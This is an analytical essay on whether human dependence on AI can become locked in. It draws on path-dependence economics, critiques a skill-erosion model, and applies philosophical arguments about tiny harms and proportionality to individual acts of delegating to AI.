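Mathematical models show how dependence on AI could become hard to reverse, but not whether it does so in any real profession. If nearly everyone in a profession uses AI year after year, they may be locked in, or working with AI may simply be better than working without it. Finding a threshold requires evidence that distinguishes the two cases. Economists have debated the same problem since the 1980s, mostly using the example of the typewriter keyboard layout.

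### Why lasting use does not prove lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, two technologies compete for buyers, who arrive in random order and keep whatever they choose. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

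Suppose half of all claims offices prefer product A by 5,000 euros a month, the other half prefer product B by the same amount, and each sale makes a product worth 100 euros a month more to the next buyer. At first, the lead goes back and forth depending on which offices happen to buy. But once one product is more than 50 sales ahead, its lead outweighs any office's preference for the other, and every later office buys it. Nobody could have predicted the winner, and a small subsidy for the loser would no longer change what offices buy. If each sale made a product less valuable instead, buyers would keep returning to whichever product was behind, and the market would stay about evenly split.

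The product that wins the market may be the worse one. In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gains 10 from A and 4 from B, although B would be better for everyone if more than 30 people adopted it. Buyers who consider only their immediate gain all choose A.

The theory's most famous case comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes had arranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming, and Remington put the machine into production in 1873. In 1880, the United States had only about 5,000 machines with this layout, and newer designs had other ways to avoid jams. But touch typing developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists then learned the layout because most offices had it, which gave offices more reason to buy it. Typists could not easily change their habits, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply,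 so the other manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had settled on the "wrong system", citing US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They tracked down the Navy report and described it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75 percent faster, while the 18 who had extra training on QWERTY became 28 percent faster. But the Dvorak group's starting speed came from its first test and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four, which cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment.

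An early lead doesn't guarantee victory either. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis recount how Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS, which could record for longer, outsold Betamax within months of reaching that market. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found that laboratory markets never stayed with an inferior product. However, a laboratory session is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

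Liebowitz and Margolis point out that history can matter without anyone having made a mistake. A market may settle by chance on one of two equally good products. People may also regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. To show that an outcome was an avoidable error, we need evidence that people knew of a better option and could have obtained it for less than it was worth.

The claims office can apply a similar test. Once it had adapted to working without AI, it would lose 80,000 euros of output a month. If its AI costs 30,000 euros a month, the office is right to keep it, and even twenty years of use would not be evidence of lock-in. If the fee rose to 100,000 euros, the office would eventually save 20,000 a month by leaving. But in the first three months it would lose 420,000 euros of output and save only 300,000 in fees, and it would need another six months to make up the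 difference. An office that kept paying for years because it couldn't survive those first three months would be locked in.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that if a better option exists, someone can usually profit by moving people to it. In Arthur's example, with 100 buyers, the owner of B could afford to spend up to 2,090 to attract early customers, while the owner of A could afford only 1,450. This is a good reason to doubt that customers will stay locked in to an inferior AI provider, because a better one can pay for their move. The argument is weaker for dependence on AI as a whole, because nobody owns the ability to work without AI. An employer who paid clerks to relearn their trade might lose them to a competitor. David made the same point about typists, whose employers had little reason to pay for skills that the typists could take to another job.

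### A claimed threshold at 0.85

The most specific claim about where a threshold lies comes from *The enrichment paradox*, by Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han. They argue that human capability collapses once AI is about 85 percent as capable as skilled people. Their model has two equations:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)(1-D)D + \delta D(1-D)\bar{D}$$

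$H$ is human capability, from 0 to 1, $K$ is AI capability on the same scale, and $D$ is the delegation rate. In the first equation, people learn only from tasks they do themselves, at a rate that depends on $\alpha$, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant $\varepsilon$ (0.01) lets them start learning with no skill. They forget as they delegate, at a rate that depends on $\beta$. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The average delegation rate, $\bar{D}$, equals $D$ if everyone behaves alike.

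These equations have a stable state in which people have lost all their skill and delegate everything. Another state, in which people are fully skilled and delegate nothing, is stable until $K$ reaches 1. The figure of 0.85 comes instead from a simulation of 100 people. Their average capability ended above 0.80 when $K$ was below 0.80, but at 0.594 when $K$ was 0.85 and at 0.162 when $K$ was 0.90.

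Park and colleagues explain the gap between 0.85 and 1 by random variation, which pushes some people past the tipping point early. But the starting conditions may explain much of it. The simulated people begin with an average skill of 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is already better than they are. With the paper's baseline rates ($\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.03$, $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$) and $K$ at 0.85, the two equations have a tipping point at a skill of about 0.94 and a delegation rate of about 0.09. A population with less skill and more delegation than this slides into dependence without any random variation. When Park and colleagues started from a skill of 0.95 and a delegation rate of 0.02, the skilled state survived at every $K$ below 1. (The simulation also limits the share of tasks that AI can do, which the printed equations leave out, so its exact tipping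 point will differ.)

The threshold depends on how skilled people are when capable AI arrives and how much they already delegate. Experienced surgeons and first-year students would have different thresholds for the same AI.

Park and colleagues' method of locating the threshold is also less informative than it seems. They look for the value of $K$ at which simulated skill falls most steeply, which was between about 0.82 and 0.92 under every setting they tried. But even a curve that falls gently has a steepest point, so finding one doesn't show that skill drops sharply there.

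Their claim that dependence is practically irreversible doesn't follow from their equations. They estimate that people with no skill would need about 2,000 time steps to regain half of it, even with AI gone. Learning at the slow initial rate would take only 1,000 steps, and in the model it speeds up as skill returns. Solving the first equation with $D = 0$ gives

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5\,\varepsilon} \approx 92.$$

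People who delegate everything lose 95 percent of their skill in about 100 steps, so they relearn roughly as fast as they forget. Dependence is still a trap while AI remains available, because people with no skill have every reason to keep delegating.

Park and colleagues also simulated compulsory practice. With $K$ at 0.9, making people do 20 percent of their tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper's summary highlights this 92 percent improvement, but the simulated people started at 0.8, so they still lost more than 60 percent of their capability. Keeping capability above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the minimum for resilience, required 40 percent practice, or two days a week.

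### Test scores and what should already be visible

Park and colleagues fitted their first equation to real-world data from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. They used maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with each country's internet adoption as its delegation rate. The model explained 94.6 percent of the variation with three shared parameters, but this is less impressive than it looks because countries differ from each other far more than most of them changed over time, and the model also needs a starting score for each country.

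More importantly, AI capability appears only in the second equation, which Park and colleagues did not fit to these scores, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence of a threshold at 0.85. The scores also come from before pupils had chatbots. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, so most of the decline came in the period that included the pandemic. The model fitted the seven OECD averages alone only slightly better than a smooth decline with no threshold did.

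The 2025 PISA results are the first since chatbots became common. Reading and maths scores fell sharply across the OECD, according to an OECD announcement discussed in *PISA 2025* (Downes, 2026). The OECD lists AI use, digital distraction and socio-economic factors as possible causes. Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) also blames excessive AI use, along with shorter attention spans and a lack of teachers. But *A first look at PISA 2025* (Ashman, 2026) found that England's results roughly held between 2022 and 2025, while scores in Scotland and Wales fell in reading and maths. Pupils in all three could use the same AI systems, so AI capability alone cannot explain the difference.

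If 0.85 were the threshold for real professions, some of them should have started to collapse by now. Park and colleagues estimate $K$ by dividing AI's scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. By this measure, GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. They also estimated how quickly skill fades in several fields. We can apply those rates to someone who has relied on AI steadily from March 2023 to December 2026:

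| Field the rate comes from | Estimated erosion rate | Skill lost by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | 0.002 a month | 9% |
| Spatial memory of GPS users | 0.01 a month | 36% |
| Colonoscopy | 0.02 a week | 98% |

A 9 percent loss could easily go unnoticed. But if the doctors in the Polish study had kept losing skill at the colonoscopy rate, they would by now find adenomas in fewer than one patient in a hundred without AI, and no collapse on that scale has been reported. So if AI caused the initial loss at all, the loss probably slows down or stops. The other two rates are also rough, because the pilots' rate equates a 38 percent failure rate on a test with a 38 percent loss of skill, and the GPS rate is inferred from a correlation.

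Many workers have relied heavily on AI for only a year or two, so the lack of a visible collapse in skills is good evidence against very fast erosion but weak evidence against a threshold that people approach slowly. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They propose testing whether skill drops suddenly as AI improves, and whether it fails to recover after AI is withdrawn.

### Slower recovery and rising variance

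Researchers may be able to detect some thresholds before a population reaches them. Far from a threshold, a system recovers quickly from small disturbances. As it gets closer, the forces that restore it weaken and it recovers more slowly, which scientists call critical slowing down. New disturbances then arrive before earlier ones have faded, so the system also varies more.

In the equations of Park and colleagues, if fully skilled people briefly delegate a little more than usual, the extra delegation fades at the rate $\lambda = \gamma(1-K)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, half of it has gone after 7 time steps when $K$ is 0.8, after 14 steps when $K$ is 0.9, and after 69 steps when $K$ is 0.98. If small random shocks of typical size $\sigma$ keep arriving, the variance of the delegation rate is approximately

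$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda},$$

so it doubles between 0.8 and 0.9 and is ten times as high at 0.98.

These signals give little warning if a large shock pushes a population over the tipping point. At 0.85, the half-life is still only about nine steps, but a population that starts with a skill of 0.8 and delegates a tenth of its tasks would collapse. A year of free AI could do the same to a profession that had shown no sign of slowing down.

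The method has had some success in ecology. In one experiment, ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a small American lake and left a neighbouring lake alone. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had fully changed. Climate scientists have also found slowing in records of several ancient abrupt changes. But records that all end in an abrupt change can't show how often the same signal appears when nothing follows, so a fair test has to count false alarms as well as successful warnings. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, ran such a test on simulated systems in which a slow part drives a faster one. When the slow part tips first, warnings for the fast part may appear only while the slow part is already tipping.

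Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose companies' use of AI rises slowly for ten years, then jumps within two, and colleges respond by closing their training courses. Enrolment figures might show warning signs only during those two years, leaving colleges little time to react.

Rising variance is also hard to measure. With 24 monthly observations, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 30 percent of its value if the months are independent. If consecutive months have a correlation of 0.6, the error is about 45 percent. A doubling between two such periods could easily be due to chance. The PISA series that Park and colleagues used has seven points in 19 years, which is far too few. The method of measurement also has to stay the same. Otherwise, a program looking for early warnings might mistake the effect of a change like the Census Bureau's rewording of its AI question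 for a threshold.

A quick recovery means different things depending on which state people return to. If clerks try AI during a free month and soon go back to their old methods, their unaided way of working is probably stable. If they return to AI within an hour of an outage ending, their reliance on it may be equally stable.

### What a study of AI reliance would have to record

A study could follow a few thousand people in one profession for several years, recording their AI use every month and testing their unaided skill at regular intervals. It should report the results separately for people who currently work with AI and those who don't, because Lambiotte's simulations suggest that the outcome depends on which group has the skill.

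The study should also measure how fast people relearn to work without AI. Researchers could pay a random sample of AI users their normal wage to work without it for three months, testing them every two weeks. They should separately follow people who give up AI by choice and record how long they persist, what they earn and why they go back. This second group would show whether people keep going long enough to relearn when no one is paying them to do so.

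Together, these two measurements determine Lambiotte's threshold of return, which is roughly $\lambda/(\lambda+k)$, where $\lambda$ is now the relearning rate and $k$ is the rate at which people abandon the attempt. Suppose people persist for ten weeks on average, but researchers know only that practice closes half the skill gap in somewhere between 5 and 20 weeks. The threshold could then be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.58 of an expert's earnings. If AI is worth 0.4 of those earnings, the profession might return to unaided work by itself or might never do so, and no amount of data on AI use would show which.

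Finally, the study needs something that changes how worthwhile AI is to use, such as a price rise or a ban that affects some regions and not others. If AI use falls when the price rises and fully recovers when the price drops back, there is little sign of hysteresis. If a temporary discount leaves use permanently higher than in comparable regions, lock-in becomes more plausible, although some people may just have discovered that they like AI. Testing whether they would be better off without AI once they had relearned their old skills would help to separate these explanations.

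### Headroom and the cost of being wrong

Liebowitz and Margolis wanted good examples of lock-in before governments acted on the theory. That is a sensible standard for claiming that a market has failed. But someone deciding how much dependence to allow can't always wait for proof, because the clearest proof that a threshold exists comes from passing it. They need an estimate of how much dependence can grow before it reaches the threshold, and that estimate should take uncertainty into account.

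Suppose a country measures its insurance industry's dependence as the share of output it would permanently lose without AI. Drills put this at 20 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. Models and relearning studies suggest a threshold at 42 percent, with a standard error of 9.5 points. The estimated distance is 22 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 9.5^2} \approx 10.$$

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 90 percent range is from about 6 to 38 points. Reporting only the estimate of 22 points would hide how uncertain it is. Almost all the uncertainty is about where the threshold lies, so even perfect drills would reduce the standard error only from 10 to 9.5. Money would be better spent on studies of relearning than on improving the drills.

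The safety margin depends on what each mistake would cost. A false alarm means paying for practice that nobody needed or giving up some of the benefits of AI. A missed threshold might mean many years of retraining and lost output. If a false alarm costs $F$, a missed threshold costs $M$, and $p$ is the probability that further dependence would cross the threshold, it is worth holding back when $pM$ is greater than $(1-p)F$, which means when

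$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If unnecessary precautions would cost 100 million euros and a missed threshold 1.9 billion, the country should hold back once the risk exceeds 5 percent. The margin is then about 16 points, which leaves 6 points of headroom. Other cost ratios give very different answers from the same measurements:

| Cost of a missed threshold compared with a false alarm | Acceptable risk | Safety margin | Headroom |
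|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0 points | 22 points |
| 3 times as high | 25% | 7 points | 15 points |
| 19 times as high | 5% | 16 points | 6 points |
| 99 times as high | 1% | 23 points | −1 point |

Two experts could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether the industry has any headroom left. A report should state the cost ratio it assumes, so that readers can substitute their own. It should also state the probability that a threshold exists, since the calculation above assumes there is one. If that probability is only 50 percent, the risk at every level of dependence is half as high, and the country can accept a smaller margin.

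The margin also has to cover the dependence that builds up before a response takes effect. The claims office's dependence kept growing for six months after it halved its delegation, and a whole industry would react more slowly. If dependence is growing by 3 points a year and new training courses take two years to have any effect, a country with a margin of 6 points has to start them now.

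## Whether one small act should be judged by its own increment

Suppose it takes ten million AI-decided claims to raise a country's dependence on AI by one percentage point. If the country has six points of headroom, a clerk who lets AI decide one more claim uses up a sixty-millionth of it. The clerk might argue that an act can be wrong because of the dependence it creates only if it leaves somebody worse off. One more claim leaves nobody noticeably worse off, so letting AI decide it can't be wrong on those grounds.

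But the same argument excuses all sixty million claims, which together use up the headroom. Philosophers have debated such arguments since the 1970s, mostly with examples about pollution, voting and meat. The problem is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and so can't object to an act with no bad results.

### Harms too small to notice

Jonathan Glover gave a classic reply in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later they feel uneasy, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit takes a noticeable amount from any one of them, so the second raid harmed nobody if unnoticeable harms count as zero.

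Glover concluded that if a hundred acts together cause one noticeable harm, each act should count as causing a hundredth of it. He applied this only to harms that come in degrees. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage might lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second, which is a small part of a real harm. An election is different, because a vote for a candidate who loses by thousands has no effect on who wins.

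Each case a clerk hands to an AI may erode the clerk's skill a little. If there is also a threshold of lock-in, a single act could decide whether the industry crosses it, though any given act almost certainly won't.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, listed five "mistakes in moral mathematics", including ignoring tiny effects and tiny chances. In one of his examples, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand men suffering from thirst in the desert, who will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. Anyone who ignores such small benefits has to say that none of the pourers has a reason to pour, although together they would give every man a full pint.

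Parfit gives the example of a nuclear engineer who ignores one-in-a-million risks. If a country had 100 reactors with 1,000 components each, and each component had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically, the country would have a catastrophe about every ten days.

An act's equal share of the total can be far from what the act changes. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, adapts an example of Parfit's in which five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each of them with five lives. The fifth person could then justify joining the other four, which saves no additional lives, and leaving someone else to die whom they could have saved.

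### A thousand steps that each look worthwhile

The same problem can arise for one person acting alone. Warren Quinn described such a case in 1990 in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may stay where he is or go up by one, and he receives 10,000 dollars for each step up. Every step looks worth taking, but by the top setting he is in so much pain that he would give back all ten million dollars to turn the device off (White 2017).

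Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) reports that Quinn thought most people are like the self-torturer in some way, for instance when they take one more bite of food. A clerk who lets AI value one more damaged roof saves twenty minutes and feels no less competent afterwards.

If ten million dollars doesn't make up for the pain, the thousand steps must do more than 10,000 dollars' worth of harm each on average. The man's mistake is to treat each one as harmless. He needn't refuse the device, because the early steps may do less harm than the money makes up for. Quinn also lets him try out different settings at the start of each week, so he could compare his current setting with zero rather than with the next one up. An office can make a similar comparison by running a drill in which it works without AI.

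This solution assumes that pain can get worse by an amount nobody can feel. Parfit accepted that it can. Kagan argued that some of the increases must be perceptible. A torture machine might have a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. With no switches on, the victim says he isn't in pain, and with all of them on he says he is. His answer must change at some point as the switches are turned on, so at least one switch must affect how he feels.

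In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden reports that Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan accused him, among other things, of merely dismissing the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing all the grains does. Hedden answers that the word "painful" may be vague, but what matters morally is how painful a state is. If every state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Two states can differ slightly in how painful they are even if no one can tell them apart.

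Philosophers haven't settled this dispute, and *What Is the Point of Helping?* still treats Nefsky's objections to Kagan as decisive. Hedden's answer seems right to me for pain, and dependence is an easier case because it isn't a feeling. A clerk whose unaided output falls from 20 claims a day to 19.9 may never notice, but would settle 22 fewer claims over a 220-day working year.

### The expected cost of one act

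Kagan's main argument is about harms that increase in jumps. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases don't affect the order, but a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to be raised and killed, so the expected effect is one chicken. If the crates held 100 chickens, the chance would be 1 in 100 and the expected effect would be the same.

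The expected harm of an act that adds to dependence can be calculated in a similar way:

$$\text{expected harm} = p \times H + g$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the act decides whether society crosses the threshold, $H$ is the harm of crossing it, and $g$ is any gradual harm the act does either way. The act is decisive only if the total would otherwise have stopped exactly one act short of the threshold.

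Suppose that crossing the threshold does 10 billion units of harm, that each act brings 5 units of benefit, and that there is no gradual harm. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere across a billion acts, and the final total will fall somewhere in that range, then $p$, the chance that one act causes the crossing, is one in a billion. Each act has an expected harm of 10 units, twice its benefit, even though it will almost certainly do no harm.

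The expected harm of one act depends on what we know about the threshold. If the threshold lies beyond any total that people will ever reach, the expected harm is zero. If it lies somewhere in the same range of 100 million acts where we expect the final total to fall, $p$ is one in 100 million and the expected harm is 100 units.

The table assumes a final total of 450 to 550 million acts. The third column shows the average expected harm per act, and the fourth shows the expected harm of one more act.

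| Where the threshold may lie (millions of acts) | Chance of crossing it | Average expected harm per act | Expected harm of one more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 50% | about 10 | 10 |
| 450 to 550 | 50% | about 10 | 100 |
| 100 to 200 | 100% | about 20 | 0 |
| Above 600 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, society is equally likely to cross the threshold and the average harm is the same, but one more act does ten times as much expected harm in the second row as in the first. In the third row, the acts together do a great deal of harm, but adding or removing one wouldn't change whether society crosses the threshold. The average can therefore greatly understate or overstate the harm of a single act.

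Gradual harm still has to be added in every row. If each act also erodes skills worth 6 units, it does more harm than good wherever the threshold lies. Once society has crossed the threshold, further acts may also make it slower or more expensive to return, and that harm belongs in $g$ too.

As with headroom, a 50 percent chance that no threshold exists halves the risk, so an act in the first row just breaks even. An act that adds ten times as much dependence as usual, such as handing over a whole procedure, has about ten times the chance of being decisive.

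### When the threshold is known to be far away

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that people often know too much for Kagan's reasoning to work. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next. By Kagan's reasoning, buying one more shirt should lead him to print about one more. But sales are almost certain to stay far below that threshold, so the expected effect is close to zero.

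As a rough estimate, if monthly sales average 15,000 and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500, buying a shirt causes less than a ten-millionth of an extra shirt to be printed. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers, because shops and wholesalers always have some surplus meat that they sell for other uses. If so, one customer's choice almost certainly doesn't affect how many animals farmers raise.

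Hedden accepts the verdict on the T-shirts but doubts that it applies to much else. A buffer moves a threshold without removing it, and someone buying a chicken doesn't know where the poultry industry's thresholds are or how many chickens other people will buy. Some effects also take years. A rancher may raise the same number of cattle after a slightly worse year, but lower profits could shrink the herd later. And the expected effect doesn't need to equal the average for buying a chicken to be wrong. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected effect of a hundredth of a chicken is enough.

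Budolfson and Hedden agree that the answer depends on the evidence. Providers' logs can help estimate how much people use AI, but there is very little evidence on where a threshold might be. Use can also grow suddenly, so it is risky to assume that the total will stay far below the threshold. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Richard's shirts become a craze, with sales equally likely to fall anywhere between 16,000 and 26,000. The expected effect of buying a shirt rises to 0.0005 shirts, which is still small but about 8,000 times as large as before. Someone who says that a threshold of dependence is out of reach therefore has to consider unlikely surges as well as the usual trend.

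Nefsky doubts that expected value can solve these problems at all. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes the objection that an individual act has either an extremely small chance of mattering or a chance of making only a tiny difference. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky summarises a different approach, in which an act can help without making a difference. Someone who pours a pint into the water cart can help relieve the men's thirst even if that pint makes no difference they can feel. Only contributions that make progress towards the outcome count as help, so a pint that makes an already full cart overflow does not count.

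We could extend this to harm by saying that an act can contribute to lock-in without deciding whether it happens. That would explain why people feel responsible for outcomes they couldn't have prevented alone. But to weigh the contribution against a benefit of 5 units, we need an amount, and it is hard to see how to get one except from the size and likelihood of the effects.

Nefsky presents the account as a defence of common sense, but common sense may be less clear on this than it seems. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that whether someone helped depends on both their intention and the difference their action made.

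### Early and late acts

An act can cause harm even if the total is still low when it occurs, as Kagan's butcher example shows. Suppose customers buy 67 chickens in a day. The 50th purchase triggers the order for a second crate, but if that customer had walked away, the next one would have triggered it. If the day's total had been exactly 50, any of the 50 customers, including the first, could have prevented the second order. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total at the end of the day, regardless of the order in which people buy.

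Suppose people have used AI 10 million times, we expect a final total of about 500 million, and the threshold lies between 450 and 550 million. If its effect lasts, one more act now has an expected harm of 100 units, the same as an act performed just before the threshold. Someone who looks only at the present total will think the act does no harm, because the threshold is at least 440 million acts away.

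An early act does less harm if its effect fades. In the claims office's running total, practice removed 10 percent of the lost output each quarter. If dependence will peak in five years, about 12 percent of today's increment will remain by then, and the expected harm falls from 100 units to 12, which still outweighs a benefit of 5. If practice removed 20 percent a quarter, only about 1 percent would remain and the act would be worthwhile. However, some effects last until the peak, such as when an act helps close a training course that nobody reopens.

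Early acts can also do more harm than late ones because they influence other people. Glover called this a spiral. When a small party gains votes, more people think it could win and vote for it next time. In Wang's model, each new user in a healthy population draws in 0.85 others on average, and those users draw in more, so one extra user leads to between six and seven in total. The harm from all of them should count when someone decides whether to encourage the first.

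Existing dependence also counts no matter who created it, so an AI provider can't leave out the dependence its competitors have created when it estimates how close a threshold is. In a similar case from his unpublished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) imagines a visitor who is invited to press a button that makes several torture victims' pain imperceptibly worse. The machines are already half primed, either by other torturers or by a flash of lightning. Parfit thought pressing the button would be equally wrong in both cases because its effect is the same.

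### When another system would have helped anyway

An AI provider might argue that if its system refused to help, the user would ask another one. Glover discussed the same excuse from a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. The excuse has some force. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that when other people are certain to cause a harm whatever one does, there is no point in refusing to take part.

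Suppose an AI system's help would give a user 5 units of benefit but add 10 units of expected harm, for a net loss of 5. If the system refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that an equally good competitor will give the same help. Refusing therefore still leaves an expected net loss of 4.5, which is only half a unit better than helping. If the competitor were certain to help, refusing would not reduce the loss at all.

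If a user can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal prevents less harm, but the user also loses less benefit. This makes the choice less important without turning a harmful act into a good one. The usual mistake is to discount only the harm. A provider that counts the full benefit of 5 units but only a tenth of the 10 units of harm will conclude that helping does 4 units of net good.

If the competitor's help would instead create more dependence, adding 12 units of harm, refusing leads to an expected net loss of 6.3, so helping is the less harmful choice. Giving hints may be better than either. It might bring a benefit of 4 units and add only 3 units of harm, a net gain of 1. The tutor in the Turkish school experiment worked this way.

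If a user goes to another provider after a refusal, the refusal can still limit the first company's power over them, but it won't make AI easier for society to give up.

A refusal may also influence what others do. Glover pointed out that a scientist who turns down a weapons job on principle could make such work slightly less respectable, and might do something more useful instead. Similarly, a provider that designs its system to maintain users' skills could pressure its competitors to do the same.

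If every provider assumes that the others will step in, none has much reason to hold back, even though together they could avoid the whole net loss. Parfit at first thought that such cases require us to judge what a group does together, but in the 1988 draft he argued that we can judge each act by its own expected effects. If holding back has no downside, even a slight chance that enough others will do the same is reason enough to do it. If it does have a downside, such as a user going without help, the chance has to be large enough to justify it.

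### What someone judging one act needs to know

We estimated earlier that the country was about 22 points from the threshold, with a standard error of 10. Crossing it would cost 1.9 billion euros. If dependence stays near its present 20 percent, each additional point has about a 0.35 percent chance of crossing the threshold, which gives an expected cost of 6.7 million euros. Each point represents ten million claims, so the expected cost is about 0.67 euros per claim.

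But if dependence is on course to reach 32 percent before it levels off, the threshold is only 12 points away, and each additional point has about a 1.9 percent chance of crossing it. The expected cost rises to about 3.70 euros a claim. If letting AI decide a claim saves 2 euros, then letting it decide the same claim is worthwhile on the first estimate and harmful on the second.

We can therefore still judge acts one at a time when there is a threshold. Each claim has its own expected cost, and charging it with the full 1.9 billion euros would rule out even the most useful help. Even a small expected cost should be counted, and estimating it requires knowing where the total is heading. A clerk handling one claim or an AI system that sees only one conversation can't work this out, so they need an estimate from someone who can follow the total, such as a regulator with access to providers'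 logs and the results of drills.

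## Setting a limit on the total and applying it to single acts

A regulator who can track total dependence on AI still has to decide how much of it the benefits justify. Moral philosophers usually approach harmful side effects through the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. It permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the harm isn't the means to the good, and the harm isn't too great for the good achieved (the proportionality condition).

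Suppose a provider's AI settles claims well, and the provider foresees that clerks will lose some skill. The provider neither wants this loss nor gains from it, so the only question is whether the loss is proportionate to the benefit. A second provider gives the same AI away so that offices will forget how to work without it and pay more later. It uses dependence as a means to profit, so it fails the doctrine's test however small the dependence is. An auditor who measured only withdrawal losses could not tell the two providers apart.

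The doctrine doesn't specify which good and harm to compare. We could weigh the good and harm of letting AI decide one claim, of a policy of letting it decide all claims of that kind, or of everything AI has done so far. Just war theorists have the most experience with this problem. Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* distinguishes a proportionality condition for a whole war from one for each act within it. A raid that kills few civilians and destroys an important target might be proportionate even if the war as a whole is not.

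### Whether past harm uses up the allowance

In *Proportionality and Time*, McMahan (2015) imagines a war whose aim is important enough to justify killing 1,000 innocent people as a side effect. The army has killed 1,000 without achieving the aim, but reliable evidence indicates that it could succeed by killing 500 more. On what McMahan calls the Quota View, the army has used up its allowance and must stop. On the Prospective View, only future deaths count, so it may continue.

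McMahan was drawn to the Quota View but rejected it because of cases like this one. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Assume that killing two people to save the five would be acceptable, but killing three would not. The bystander pulls the switch, but it malfunctions and kills two people nearby. The bystander then repairs it. A stranger who took over now could surely divert the trolley, killing one person to save five. McMahan sees no reason why the bystander may not do the same.

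One worry is that an army could keep restarting the count for ever. McMahan replies that a government whose forecasts keep failing should trust the next one less, so continuing would soon become disproportionate. Rodin (2011), in *Ending War*, thinks that ignoring past losses would permit almost unlimited escalation. One of Rodin's remedies is to require much stronger evidence for a revised estimate than for the original.

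Victor Tadros sorted the possible positions into four, which Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, puts into one formula:

$$B_{\text{now}} = B_{\text{start}} - xL$$

Here $B_{\text{start}}$ is the number of deaths the aim could justify at the outset, $L$ is the number of deaths so far, and $x$ is the weight given to past deaths. Suppose $B_{\text{start}}$ and $L$ are both 10,000. On the Quota View, $x$ is 100 percent, so the aim could justify no more deaths. On the Prospective View, $x$ is zero, so it could justify another 10,000. On a version of the Discount View where $x$ is 80 percent, it could justify another 2,000. On the Addition View, $x$ is negative because success would partly redeem the earlier deaths. If $x$ is minus 20 percent, the aim could justify the army killing 12,000 more people.

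*Moral Sunk Costs* (Lazar, 2018) defends the Discount View, on which our reasons to pursue a goal weaken as the costs mount but never fall below some minimum. The alternatives are the Quota View, which would forbid someone who had already killed one person from taking a tiny further risk to save five, and the Prospective View, which would allow the same large risk again and again. Lazar notes that the problem also arises in environmental regulation and public health.

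Dependence on AI differs from deaths in war because past help changes what the next act will do. Take the country from earlier, which is about 22 points from its threshold, with a standard error of 10, and would lose 1.9 billion euros by crossing it. Each point of dependence comes from ten million AI-decided claims, and each claim saves 2 euros. The country considers adding dependence in steps of five points. On today's estimates, the steps compare as follows:

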